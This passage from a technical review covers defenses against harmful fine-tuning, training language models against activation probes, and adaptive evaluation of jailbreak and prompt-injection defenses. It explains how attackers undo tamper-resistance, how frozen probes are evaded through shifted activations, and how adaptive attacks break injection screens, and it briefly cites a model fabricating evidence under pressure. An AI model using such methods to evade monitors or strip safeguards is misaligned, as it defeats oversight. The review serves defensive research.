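The researchers used a deliberately simple attack, training a small adapter on 9,000 harmful requests and answers from BeaverTails. Each run made three passes through the data, or 3,375 steps, at a peak learning rate of $10^{-5}$, $3\times10^{-5}$ or $10^{-4}$. They saved the model at 21 points and measured its mean StrongREJECT score on 1,000 unseen harmful prompts and its accuracy on 600 questions from four general tests. Testing six defenses on four models at three learning rates took 72 runs, and the undefended models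 added 12 more.

In all 72 defended runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. The StrongREJECT score rose by 0.372 on average, but the rises ranged from 0.022 to 0.520, so in some runs harmfulness barely increased. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models ended up almost as harmful as the undefended one, with scores between 0.515 and 0.527 compared with 0.528. In most defended runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, as it did in the undefended model. Zloczower and colleagues conclude that most defenses delay harmful fine-tuning rather than prevent it, but this early rise suggests that the delay was often short.

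Some runs went differently. The table shows four of them, all at the highest learning rate, with general accuracy as a fraction.

| Defended model | Harm score at the end | Accuracy at release | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama-2 | 0.393 | 0.451 | 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr | 0.521 | 0.574 | 0.501 |
| VAA on Qwen3 | 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.255 |
| VAA on Zephyr | at most 0.069 | 0.425 | 0.378 |

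Vaccine on Llama-2 failed, since the attacker ended up with a model more harmful and more capable than the released one. With CTRAP on Zephyr, the attacker gained harmfulness but lost about an eighth of the model's accuracy, which is some self-destruction but far from a collapse. With VAA on Qwen3, the model did collapse. Its harm score peaked at 0.363 and then fell, while its accuracy dropped to roughly chance level for four-option questions. This was the largest loss of ability in the table, although VAA is an anchoring defense and wasn't designed to cause one.

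VAA on Zephyr is the strongest result for any defense in the study. Its harm score never exceeded 0.069 at any of the three learning rates. However, the defense had already cut the model's accuracy on the general questions by more than a third, from 0.664 at release to 0.425, and the low harm score may partly reflect that damage. Zloczower and colleagues add that an attack longer than 3,375 steps might still succeed.

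The experiment is also limited to one random seed per run, one dataset and one training objective. The attacker trained on the same 9,000 examples three times, so the experiment tests longer training but not more data. None of the six defenses follows the information-removal template, so the experiment did not test RepNoise or its relatives. The researchers chose the settings for four of the defenses using the same general questions they later used to measure capability. They had to adapt SAM-unlearning to preserve refusals because it was built to remove hazardous biology knowledge, so its results are weak evidence about the original method.

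However, the researchers varied only the attack's length and learning rate and did not tailor it to any defense, so it was far from the strongest available. A more determined attacker would probably do at least as well.

### How soon resistance fails

The early checkpoints can't show how little training an attacker needs. The learning rate rose gradually over the first 337 steps, so a model saved at step 104 had trained at less than a third of the peak rate throughout. Someone planning a 104-step attack would use a shorter schedule, which would probably have more effect.

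As a side check in the INSEP paper, Brugere and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on harmful data for only 100 steps, with and without each of the seven defenses, over three seeds. The undefended model had a StrongREJECT score of 0.727. The defended models scored from 0.705 for Representation Rerouting to 0.790 for latent adversarial training, all within 0.07 of the undefended model, and four of the seven did slightly worse than no defense. INSEP scored 0.717. Under the worst abliteration attack on the same base model, INSEP scored 0.146 and the undefended model 0.832.

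Most of these defenses were not designed to resist fine-tuning, so their failure isn't surprising. Booster was designed for this, but its harm score was still 0.759. However, the test covered only one small model, and the reported table gives harm scores but no measure of the model's remaining ability.

Brugere and colleagues left harmful fine-tuning out of their main comparison partly because it "fails to differentiate defenses". That is a reasonable way to keep a ranking informative, but the resulting ranking describes protection against an attacker who doesn't run 100 steps of fine-tuning.

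### Is delay a kind of robustness?

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) offers a vocabulary for this question. It defines strong resistance as harmfulness that stays below a chosen threshold $\phi$ for any number of training steps. Weak resistance only requires that crossing the threshold take more steps than the attacker can afford. The difference can be written in terms of the first harmful step,

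$$t_\phi(\theta) = \min_{\eta}\ \min\left\{t : f(\theta_t^{\eta}) > \phi\right\}$$

where $\theta_t^{\eta}$ is the model after $t$ steps at learning rate $\eta$ and $f$ measures its harmfulness. Strong resistance means that $t_\phi$ is infinite, and weak resistance against a budget of $T$ steps means that $t_\phi > T$. The minimum over learning rates belongs in the formula because the attacker chooses the rate. The 2024 paper accordingly advises evaluators to try rates from too low for any learning to high enough to ruin the model.

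The attacker's learning rate can change the answer. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, counted the steps needed to bring Llama-3.1-8B models above 60% accuracy on WMDP's biosecurity questions. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, a TAR model had reached only 31% after 510 steps, but at $10^{-5}$ it passed 60% after about 66. An undefended model needed 93 steps at $10^{-6}$, 20 at $10^{-5}$, and 10 at the highest rate tested. A developer who tried only the lowest rate would have reported that the TAR model resisted for more than 510 steps, although an attacker could succeed in about 66.

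By that count, TAR made the attack take six or seven times as long, though part of the difference arose because the undefended model began with more of the knowledge. The extra training is trivial in absolute terms. An attacker who tried 40 settings for 66 steps each would use 2,640 steps, fewer than in a single run by Zloczower and colleagues. The pattern seems common. According to a review by Casper and colleagues that Hossain and colleagues cite, developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while other researchers' tests show resistance to only several hundred.

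Some researchers have tried to create much longer delays by reshaping the loss that the attacker has to descend. The relevant property is curvature, or how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. Where curvature is high, gradient descent has to take small steps or it overshoots. A classical result for well-behaved losses describes the progress from initial weights $\theta_0$ toward the best weights $\theta^*$:

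$$\|\theta_t - \theta^*\|^2 \le \left(1 - \frac{1}{\kappa}\right)^t \|\theta_0 - \theta^*\|^2$$

The condition number $\kappa$ is the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. At $\kappa = 10$ the right-hand side halves in about 7 steps, and at $\kappa = 1{,}000$ in about 693. But Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) point out in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* that the formula gives only an upper limit on the remaining distance. An attacker may need far fewer steps than the formula gives, even when $\kappa$ is large. Nguyen and Le's defense, BECON, therefore raises the condition number and also flattens the harmful loss around the released weights. The flattening term simulates a single harmful step, as Booster's does, which makes it another look-ahead defense in Zloczower and colleagues' terms.

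Rosati and colleagues developed SpecDef, which multiplies the largest singular values of a few weight matrices (roughly, how strongly each matrix can stretch its input) by a huge factor, then inserts extra layers that cancel the effect on the output. The model behaves as before, but the curvature of its loss is so high that ordinary fine-tuning breaks it. With a factor of 10,000, fine-tuning to restore hazardous knowledge diverged at all five learning rates and with all three seeds. Even much larger factors changed the model's benchmark scores by at most one point. Three optimizers that account for curvature or geometry also failed at high factors.

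SpecDef nearly prevents harmful fine-tuning when the attacker trains the model as released. It offers little protection against someone who understands the method, because they can multiply the extra layers back together. Rosati and colleagues prove that disguising the change wouldn't help, since an attacker can split each layer into $k$ layers and reduce the largest singular value from $M$ to $M^{1/k}$. With $M = 10{,}000$ and $k = 4$, the value falls to 10, and the attacker adds three layers for each original one. They conclude that an informed attacker can undo any defense that works by slowing convergence, with overhead that grows only linearly with model size. The proof depends on assumptions about the network, such as bounded inputs and components that don't amplify signals without limit.

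Rosati and colleagues therefore distinguish a safety regime, where nobody is trying to break the model, from a security regime, where motivated attackers have varying skill and money. In the safety regime, resistance guards against accidental misuse and helps developers show that they acted responsibly. SpecDef may be worth having there, even though the theorem rules out a guarantee in the security regime.

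Specifying the attacker's budget resolves much of the disagreement over whether delay counts. If a company fine-tunes models for its customers and caps the number of steps, a defense that lasts until the cap is as good as one with strong resistance. After an open-weight release there is no cap, so the natural comparison is with the attacker's cost of getting a harmful model another way. Both the 2024 paper and Rosati and colleagues exclude attackers who could train a model from scratch. A delay that raised the cost of fine-tuning close to the cost of the alternative would count as prevention, but delays of tens or hundreds of steps fall many orders of magnitude short.

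Self-destruction doesn't depend on delay, so the convergence theorem doesn't obviously apply to it. But Zloczower and colleagues trained only on harmful answers, so their experiment can't show how much of the accuracy lost in the CTRAP and VAA runs would return if the attacker mixed in harmless examples.

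## Can a model be trained against probes of its own activations without misleading them?

Defenses against ablation and fine-tuning differ in their data, simulated attacks and settings, so it is hard to tell how much of a failure comes from optimizing the metric. Probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's activations, allow a cleaner comparison. A developer can train the model to lower a probe's score and either keep the original probe throughout or refit it as the model changes, with everything else kept the same. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, from September 2026, makes this comparison in two language models.

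### A probe's score as a loss

A linear probe multiplies an activation $\mathbf{h}$ by a weight vector $\mathbf{w}$ and adds a constant $b$:

$$z(\mathbf{h}) = \mathbf{w}^{\mathsf{T}}\mathbf{h} + b$$

A positive $z$ means that the probe classifies the token as harmful. To fit the probe, the researchers run the model on answers already labeled harmful or harmless, then adjust $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ until the scores match the labels. Training the model reverses the roles. The probe stays fixed during each update, and the model's weights change to lower the loss

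$$\mathcal{L}_p(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\text{ReLU}\big(1+z(\mathbf{h}_t)\big)$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens in the answers that the model has just written, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. A token that scores 2 adds 3 to the sum, and a token that scores $-1$ or less adds nothing.

This loss depends only on where the activations lie, so a model can lower it without changing its answers. Suppose harmful tokens score 2 and harmless ones $-2$. If training adds the same vector to every activation and this lowers every score by 3, the harmful tokens score $-1$ and the harmless ones $-5$. The loss is now zero, but the two groups are as far apart as before. Refitting the probe cancels this gain, because raising $b$ by 3 restores the original scores and the loss. Training then has to lower the loss in another way, such as by making the model's answers less harmful.

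### Frozen and updated probes

The main experiments needed models that comply with harmful requests, so that any improvement would have to come from the probes. The researchers used Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, whose developers never trained it to refuse, and a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct they had abliterated with Heretic. They fitted the probes at layer 19 of each model, using 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers from BeaverTails.

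They compared four detectors. The simplest was a single linear probe. Another combined 16 linear probes and counted a token as harmless only if none of them flagged it. The other two first passed the activation through a small nonlinear layer, which allows a curved boundary, and then used one probe or 16.

Training ran for up to 50 steps. At each step, the model answered eight harmful and eight harmless prompts, the detector scored the answers, and training updated a small adapter. A second loss term kept the model's answers to ordinary instructions close to the original ones. In the frozen condition, the detector never changed. In the continuously updated condition, the researchers refitted it after every step, starting from its current weights and using the same labeled answers. In a third condition, they discarded the weights and fitted a new detector from scratch each time.

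With frozen detectors, the probe loss fell to zero, but the average StrongREJECT score on 100 JailbreakBench prompts stayed above 0.40 for every model and detector. The activations had shifted much as in the example above, so the frozen probe no longer flagged the harmful answers the model still wrote. Continuously updating the detectors reduced harmfulness.

From the checkpoints in each run that kept at least 95% of the original model's performance on three general tests, the researchers then picked the one that was least harmful on JailbreakBench. The table shows these checkpoints' StrongREJECT scores on 40 prompts from another benchmark, ClearHarm, with and without prefilling. It also includes a baseline trained with DPO on 750 pairs of harmful and harmless answers.

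| Training | Mistral, plain request | Mistral, prefilling | Llama, plain request | Llama, prefilling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| DPO | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| One linear probe, frozen | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| One linear probe, updated | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| 16 nonlinear probes, frozen | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| 16 nonlinear probes, updated | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

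Frozen and updated probes gave very different scores in every column. Fitting a new probe from scratch at each step gave scores closer to those from updating than to those from freezing in every column, and for one linear probe on Llama's plain requests it scored 0.10, better than updating. The training did not include prefilling, so the low scores in those columns are a gain beyond what it simulated. The original Llama 3 8B Instruct, with its ordinary refusal training intact, scored 0.59 after prefilling.

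Smaller differences in the table may mean little, because the same updated Llama checkpoint scored 0.22 on 40 plain requests in one experiment and 0.35 on the same requests in another. The researchers also ran GCG, but on the untrained models, requests with its optimized string scored only 0.52 and 0.34, compared with 0.73 and 0.76 for plain requests. An attacker could always leave the string off, so low GCG scores on the trained models are almost no additional evidence that those models are robust.

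### What the models write instead

The probe loss penalizes harmful activations without specifying a good answer, and the trained models rarely refused. When the detectors were continuously updated, explicit refusals made up at most 1% of the answers at the selected checkpoints. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, one Llama model interpreted "bomb" as slang for a delicious dish and gave a chicken recipe. Other answers looked compliant but contained only placeholders, such as a code comment where the harmful part would be.

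A large share of the answers, particularly from Mistral, were repetitive or broken. This damage resembles what lowered AMRA's harm scores, but it is local, because the models kept most of their ability on general tests and refused no more than 6% of safe prompts that sound dangerous. A broken answer to a harmful request protects against misuse, but it is worse for someone whose legitimate question the model mistakes for a harmful one. The general tests and the count of refusals might not show that.

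The researchers also trained Qwen3-14B, a model that reasons before answering, against probes for dishonesty. They measured honesty with 100 prompts from MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's answers under pressure with its answers when asked plainly. In one prompt, the user demands an article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed. The original model invented whistleblowers and a declassified memo, while a trained model objected that the fossil evidence was overwhelming.

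The share of honest answers rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe, 0.70 with 16 nonlinear probes and 0.75 with 16 linear ones, with almost no loss of general ability. The answers stayed coherent, so the gain doesn't come from breaking the model. The gain is probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers reported the checkpoint with the highest MASK score in each run. All of these runs updated the probes continuously, so we can't tell from them how much of the improvement came from the updating.

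### Can new probes still detect the property?

Some researchers oppose any training on a model's internals because they want to keep them for auditing. If a model learns to produce activations that look honest, an auditor loses a way to catch it lying. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, argued against a general prohibition in *It Is Reasonable to Research How to Use Model Internals in Training* (2026). He was more worried about probes that developers retrain regularly than about frozen ones. He expected that a developer who trained against a frozen probe could probably fit a new one that worked afterward. He thought repeated refitting would make the training more effective and might leave a model that is hard to probe at all.

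The September results support his expectations about frozen probes and about effectiveness. They do not show the loss of detectability that he feared. The researchers fitted new linear probes to the trained models and measured ranking accuracy on unseen labeled answers:

| Model and property | Before training | After, one updated probe | After, 16 updated probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, harmfulness | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
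| Llama, harmfulness | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3, dishonesty | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Training lasted at most 50 steps, though, which is little compared with a developer's full safety training. When the researchers refitted the detector from scratch at every step, some of the model's later layers became harder to probe. Nanda's concern might therefore still prove right in longer runs.

New probes also worked on the models trained against frozen detectors, with ranking accuracies of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness, but those models still answered harmful requests. A high score for a new probe therefore shows that an auditor can still read the property, but not whether training improved the behavior. Separability in the circuit breaker tests didn't show this either, since it was nearly perfect for both the defended and the undefended model.

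A probe also may not measure exactly the property its developer intended. In a harmless recipe from a trained Llama model, a new probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb". It may partly track vocabulary associated with harm, as the whitened direction in the INSEP experiments seemed to track topic and wording. The dishonesty probes fitted to one dataset had a ranking accuracy of only 0.73 on MASK, even before training. An auditor who relied on them would have missed much of the dishonesty the benchmark measures.

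A probe can also become outdated when nobody trains against it. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, probed for which item in a prompt belongs to which name, a property unrelated to safety. During ordinary reinforcement learning on coding tasks, with no probe in the loss, a frozen probe's accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714. A refitted probe reached 0.792, so about half of the drop came from using an old probe. A drop in a frozen probe's accuracy is therefore not enough to show that a model has learned to evade it.

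Other work does find that optimization can defeat activation monitors. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) found that whether training produces honesty or evasion depends on the detector's accuracy, the amount of exploration during training and the strength of the penalty for departing from the original model.

### An earlier test on toxicity

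In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) had already compared two ways of using a probe's score. They prompted Gemma-3-1B, a small model without safety training, to respond to toxic online comments. Their probes took as input the average layer-20 activation over a response. They used a separate text classifier to label the probes' training data and later to count toxic responses to 100 new prompts.

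The first method used the probe only to choose training data. The original model wrote five responses to each of 10,000 prompts. For each prompt, the response with the lowest probe score became the preferred answer for DPO, and the one with the highest became the rejected answer. For comparison, the researchers also used the text classifier to choose pairs. The second method put a frozen probe into the loss, as the September experiments did. The model was trained to imitate toxic comments, with a penalty on the probe's score meant to keep its own responses from becoming toxic.

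| Training | Toxic responses | Ranking accuracy of new probes |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, classifier chooses the pairs | 11% | 0.770 |
| DPO, one probe chooses the pairs | 14% | 0.926 |
| Imitation, no probe | 38% | 0.958 |
| Imitation, one frozen probe in the loss | 35% | 0.973 |

The original model gave toxic responses to 22% or 23% of the prompts. Choosing pairs with a probe lowered that to 14%, while the frozen penalty changed it by only three responses in 100, which could easily be chance. Using ten probes instead of one did not reduce toxicity further with either method, although it raised the ranking accuracy of new probes after DPO to 0.992. Wehner and Fritz ran each experiment with one random seed and caution that the results are noisy.

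The DPO result need not conflict with the failure of frozen probes in September. Wehner and Fritz never updated their probe either, but it scored responses that the original model had written before DPO began, so moving the activations during training could not change which response the probe had preferred. Tramèr and colleagues protected image classifiers in a similar way by taking adversarial images from other, unchanging networks. Errors in the probe's choices can still mislead such training, but the model can't create new errors by shifting its activations. A probe score can also serve as a reward in reinforcement learning, as in *Features as Rewards* (2026), which used one to reduce hallucinations.

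When Wehner and Fritz did put a frozen probe into the loss, their results agreed with the later ones. Behavior hardly improved, and they suspect that training lowered all the probe's scores without changing their order. Such a uniform shift doesn't affect ranking accuracy, which was still 0.942 for the frozen probe. But a monitor with a fixed alarm threshold could miss most of the toxic responses until someone reset the threshold.

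It is less clear why new probes worked so much better after probe-based DPO than after classifier-based DPO. Wehner and Fritz suggest that the model keeps the features the probe reads because they help it tell apart responses with different probe scores. However, the model never receives the scores, only the chosen pairs, and the gap comes from single runs. If the gap holds up, it would mean that training on outputs alone can also make a model harder to audit, which would weaken the case for treating training on internals as uniquely dangerous.

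### Refitting ablation and tamper-resistance targets

The probe experiments support refitting any metric that depends on an estimate made from the model's internals. In the earlier notation for harm under an attack, let $a_{\theta_0}$ be an attack estimated on the original weights and $a_\theta$ the same kind of attack re-estimated on the current weights. A frozen metric measures $H(\theta, a_{\theta_0})$, which training can lower by making the old estimate obsolete. Refitting measures $H(\theta, a_\theta)$ instead, and INSEP already does something similar by re-estimating its refusal direction at every step. Both attacks belong to the same simulated family $\mathcal{S}$, so refitting measures harm under $\mathcal{S}$ more accurately but does not cover attacks outside it.

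Refitting also helps only if the new estimate is good. A developer can check a refitted probe by testing it on labeled answers kept out of the fitting. For a refusal direction, the developer must also check whether ablating it still changes what the current model does. The directions that Xie and colleagues recomputed while training DeepRefusal often failed this test.

Unlike the frozen probes, tamper-resistance losses are already updated as the model changes. Each round of TAR simulates an attack starting from the model's current weights, so an outdated attack can't explain why adapters, abliteration or unfamiliar training settings weakened TAR's protection.

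The models trained against updated probes had the same kind of gap when the researchers attacked their weights. Heretic changed these models' harm scores by between $-0.03$ and $+0.07$, although it raised the original Llama 3 8B Instruct from 0.09 to 0.76. But Heretic keeps the edit that leaves the fewest refusals, and the updated models hardly ever refuse, which gave the search little basis for choosing between edits. The Llama models had also been through Heretic once before the probe training began. The search still raised harm by 0.18 to 0.22 in three of the four models whose probes the researchers had refitted from scratch. A fairer test would score how useful the edited model's answers are, and the researchers point out that their attacks did not adapt to the defense.

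Fine-tuning on harmless conversations undid the training. After 75 updates on 400 such conversations, the harm score of the model trained against 16 continuously updated probes rose from 0.09 to 0.83, and three other probe-trained Llama models became similarly harmful. The original Llama 3 8B Instruct stayed at 0.12 after the same fine-tuning. When at least 20% of the conversations were harmful, all the models, including the original, scored between 0.66 and 0.87. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that further training easily overrides the small adapter that had made an abliterated model safe. Neither the refitted probes nor the prefilling test had revealed this weakness.

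## How can an evaluation tell real robustness from a fitted metric?

Whether a defense looks successful depends on the attacks evaluators choose. The probe-trained models, for example, looked successful until the researchers fine-tuned them. Developers tend to choose attacks they had in mind when they built the defense. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues showed how much this choice matters by retesting 12 published defenses with attacks adapted to each one.

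### Twelve defenses, tested again

Some of the 12 defenses are meant to stop jailbreaks, in which the user wants harmful help. Most are meant to stop prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in an email or web page that a model handles for a user. Three of the defenses change the wording of the prompt, three train the model, four add a separate program that screens text, and two rely on a test that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. Only Representation Rerouting trains on an internal depth metric, so the study is mainly evidence about evaluation methods.

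The researchers used general attack methods, including reinforcement learning and a search in which a language model proposes variations, and adapted the attacks using feedback from the defended system. MetaSecAlign, which trains a model to ignore injected instructions, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on a fixed set of attacks, but 96% under the adaptive search. For two prompt-based defenses, the rate rose from as low as 1% to above 95%. PIGuard did best of the four screening programs, but the search still succeeded against it 71% of the time.

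A reinforcement-learning attack that wrote ordinary text succeeded against rerouting on 100% of the HarmBench requests, whereas the average success rate across the original tests had been below 10%. Unlike the input-embedding attack that overturned the first robustness claim, this one didn't need control over the model's input vectors. Nasr and colleagues don't report the same attack on an undefended version, so we can't tell from this result how much effort rerouting adds for an attacker.

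The researchers also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. On the 29 prompt-injection scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, the participants together broke all 29, and the search broke 20 (69%). The comparison favors the people, because a scenario counted as broken if anyone succeeded, while the search had only one run of up to 800 queries. Of the three participants who tried every scenario, the best broke 75%, and the search beat the other two. Even so, an evaluation that used only the search would have made nine breakable scenarios look secure.

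### Six checks

An evaluator can guard against most of the errors in earlier sections with six checks.

| Check | Error it catches |
|---|---|
| Attacks from families absent in training | Resistance only to the simulated attack |
| A budget that grows until success levels off | A slow attack that looks like a failed one |
| An undefended reference under the same attacks | Credit for robustness the model already had |
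| Several training seeds and attack seeds | A lucky run |
| A new estimate of the internal metric by another method | A metric that improved only where the loss measured it |
| An unconstrained attack that should always succeed | An attack too weak to reveal anything |

An evaluation can use new prompts and still test a kind of attack that the model was trained against. Brugere and colleagues tested INSEP on compliant openings it had not seen, but its training had included prefilling attacks. When they added INSEP's prefilling term to ReFAT, ReFAT's harm score under prefilling on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.532 to 0.199. Much of ReFAT's weakness had therefore come from the attacks used in its training. INSEP scored 0.062 even without the term, so training against prefilling didn't explain the whole difference between the two methods.

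Familiar attacks can also be combined in new ways. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), a study of repeated jailbreak attempts, discusses SAGE, a defense with a reported success rate of 99% that held against each component of the study's attack separately but not against the combination. The paper therefore advises researchers to treat a defense's success rate as conditional on both which attacks they tried and how they combined them.

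Evaluators may also need to adapt an attack to the defense. JBShield, which screens prompts by looking for two concepts in the model's activations, reportedly had a 0% attack success rate in some settings. Derya and Sunar adapted the GCG attack to avoid triggering one of the two concepts. The adapted attack succeeded 46.2% of the time on average across five configurations on Llama-3-8B, and 53.4% in the strongest.

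The budget check matters because a defense can make each attempt less likely to succeed without stopping a persistent attacker. In the human contest, MELON, one of the defenses with a hidden test, cut the share of successful submissions against one Gemini model from 11.1% to 0.4%. If attempts were independent and each succeeded with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts would be

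$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If each attempt succeeds 0.4% of the time and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 500 attempts is about 87%. Real attempts aren't independent, since people learn from failures and repeat themselves, but the example shows why *Depth, Not Breadth* recommends reporting success at a stated budget alongside success per attempt.

*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) proposes a common scale for such budgets, the total number of arithmetic operations an attack uses. It plots attack success against this total and finds how many operations are needed to reach a chosen success rate. Attacks that use gradients can then be compared with attacks that rewrite prompts. The scale would also show when a comparison between weight edits is unfair, since Heretic took 4 to 21 times as long as standard ablation in Brugere and colleagues' tests.

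An attack can stop improving while the system is still vulnerable. Nasr and colleagues' search usually plateaued after 100 to 200 queries, well short of its limit, but people later broke scenarios where it had failed. In some of the 3,375-step fine-tuning runs discussed earlier, by contrast, harm might have kept rising if training had continued.

### What to compare, and how often

Nasr and colleagues' results for GPT-5 Mini, an OpenAI model, show why the undefended model has to be tested against the strong attack as well as the weak one. A fixed attack from the AgentDojo benchmark succeeded 0% of the time on this model, both with every defense they tried and with none. Reporting only the defended rate would have meant crediting the defense with the model's own resistance. The adaptive search succeeded 75% of the time on the undefended model, 47% with Spotlighting, which marks off text from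 outside sources, and 81% with a screening program from Protect AI.

When a defense adds an internal metric to ordinary safety training, a useful second reference is a copy of the model trained on the same data without the metric, as in the ReFAT and INSEP papers. The evaluator can then see how much of the gain remains. Without this comparison, gains from extra refusal training can be mistaken for an effect of the metric.

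Results can vary by chance both when researchers train the defense and when they estimate the attack. According to Brugere and colleagues' survey of eight earlier defenses, the papers for six reported no repetition over seeds, and none varied the seed for both training and attack. In their own experiments on Qwen2.5-7B, AMRA's composite score, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.416 over three training runs with a standard error of 0.197. That implies a standard deviation of about 0.34 between runs, so a single run could have made AMRA look very good or useless. INSEP's standard error was 0.016.

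The number of seeds needed depends on the claim. A claim about a training method needs several training runs, while a claim about a single released model needs only repeated attacks. Attacks need the most repetition when they rarely succeed. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, changing the seed barely changed the success rate per attempt, but the attack's measured coverage on one Gemma model went from 15 to 8 because only 0.22% of attempts succeeded. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, which found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

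An evaluator who re-estimates the metric needs a different method as well as fresh data. Derya and Sunar recalibrated JBShield with 10 to 50 examples of each kind of prompt, and their attack kept working because each recalibration rebuilt the same kind of detector. With INSEP, changing the method did show that the metric was partly fitted. But a new estimate tests only the metric. Refitted probes could detect harmful requests even in models that still answered them, so the evaluator must measure behavior too.

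The sixth check also applies to benchmarks. Schwinn and Geisler recommended it after breaking rerouting with an unconstrained attack on the input embeddings. In TamperBench, Hossain and colleagues found that their own embedding attack raised harm only mildly on models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Scoring may explain part of the difference between the two results, since TamperBench's StrongREJECT score also grades the quality of an answer, and Schwinn and Geisler counted the best of up to 20 answers. Until someone strengthens the TamperBench attack, its mild scores are weak evidence that the models resist embedding attacks.

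### Averages and the attacker's choice

Suppose a defended model has a harm score of 0.05 under four attacks and 0.80 under a fifth. The average is

$$\frac{4\times0.05+0.80}{5}=0.20$$

An attacker who can choose among the attacks gets 0.80. The average also depends on which attacks the evaluator includes. Adding four that each score 0.05 would lower it to 0.13 without making the model any safer.

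Latent adversarial training (LAT) came close to this example in Brugere and colleagues' tests on Qwen2.5-7B. Its harm score averaged 0.355 over five attacks, about 30% below the undefended model's 0.504. But LAT gave no protection against Heretic, which scored 0.862 against LAT and 0.847 against the undefended model.

Even the highest score in such a list can understate the risk, because each score is itself an average over requests. If one attack works on half of the requests and another works on the other half, each has a success rate of 50%, but someone who tries both gets an answer to every request. In general, for $n$ requests,

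$$\max_a \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x} H(x,a)\ \le\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\max_a H(x,a)$$

where $H(x,a)$ is the harm of the answer to request $x$ under attack $a$. The right-hand side is the better measure for open weights, because an attacker can keep several edited copies of a model and ask all of them. It assumes that the attacker can recognize the best answer, which may be hard when the topic is technical.

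Averages are still useful. Hossain and colleagues report the worst score to measure the greatest risk, and the average over malicious attacks to indicate how much searching an attacker might have to do. A model with a low average and a high maximum would stop some careless attackers but fail against a patient one. The maximum is more sensitive to noise than the average, so evaluators should repeat the strongest attack with new seeds.

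### Low harm from a damaged model

To keep damaged models from ranking as safe ones, Brugere and colleagues combine harm with measures of damage in a composite score:

$$\text{Composite} = (1-\text{Harm})\times\min(\text{coherence},\ \text{directness},\ 1-\text{over-refusal})\times\min\left(1,\frac{\text{MMLU}}{\text{MMLU}_{\text{base}}}\right)$$

Coherence is the share of responses that are well formed, and directness is the share that address the question. The last factor compares the model's MMLU score with the undefended model's. Because the formula takes the minimum of the three behavioral measures, a high coherence score can't make up for a low directness score.

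LAT on Llama-3.2-1B had an average harm score of 0.003, far below the undefended model's 0.600. It also refused 86.8% of harmless prompts, and its MMLU accuracy fell from 0.467 to 0.309. Its composite score was therefore

$$0.997\times0.132\times\frac{0.309}{0.467}\approx0.087$$

The undefended model scored 0.376, so the formula ranks a model with weak refusals above one that refuses nearly everything. AMRA on Gemma-2-2B had a harm score of 0.007, but only 17.0% of its responses addressed the question, and its composite score was 0.083, compared with 0.660 for the undefended model. INSEP had a higher harm score than either damaged model on the same base model, so ranking by harm alone would have ranked the damaged models above it.

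General tests can miss such damage. Qwen2.5-7B defended with AMRA kept about 85% of the undefended model's MMLU accuracy, but only 54% of its responses were coherent. MMLU asks a model to pick one of four options, which is much easier than writing a page of coherent text.

Refusal counts can also mislead because the methods used to produce them make mistakes. Brugere and colleagues compared a search for refusal phrases with a language-model judge on 500 harmful prompts. The two methods disagreed on 180 responses from a model trained with ART. The researchers read these by hand and found that 163 were evasive replies that claimed not to understand the request. The phrase search had counted them as compliance, and the judge had counted them as refusals. The researchers followed up on all 163 in case the model was only stalling, and none of the follow-ups produced a harmful answer. The judge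 made mistakes too, marking 37 harmful answers from INSEP as refusals, often because the model had added a warning before helping.

The choices made in building a composite score also affect the ranking. A model with a harm score of 0.5 and no damage scores 0.5, and so does a perfectly safe model that refuses half of all harmless prompts, though the two would pose quite different problems for a developer. On Mistral-7B, Representation Rerouting gave coherent responses only 62% of the time but still had the highest composite score when the researchers used the worst attack instead of the average.

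That substitution also changes other rankings. Averaged over the eight base models, LAT ranked fourth of the eight entries on the version with average harm, and the undefended models ranked sixth. On the worst-case version, LAT fell to seventh, just above the undefended models. ReFAT scored below the undefended models on the first version and above them on the second. Readers need the separate measurements to see whether a difference comes from robustness, damage or the formula.

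### What the checks can't rule out

A published set of tests can become a target. Researchers who know that reviewers will run five particular attacks have a reason to train against all five, and the results then no longer show how the defense handles unfamiliar attacks. MetaSecAlign's fall from near-perfect scores on a fixed set of attacks shows that such scores can mean little, whether or not its developers aimed at them. Hossain and colleagues deliberately tuned defenses against a weakened fine-tuning attack, and the gains disappeared under the full-strength version. Nasr and colleagues warn against treating automated attacks, including their own, as targets.

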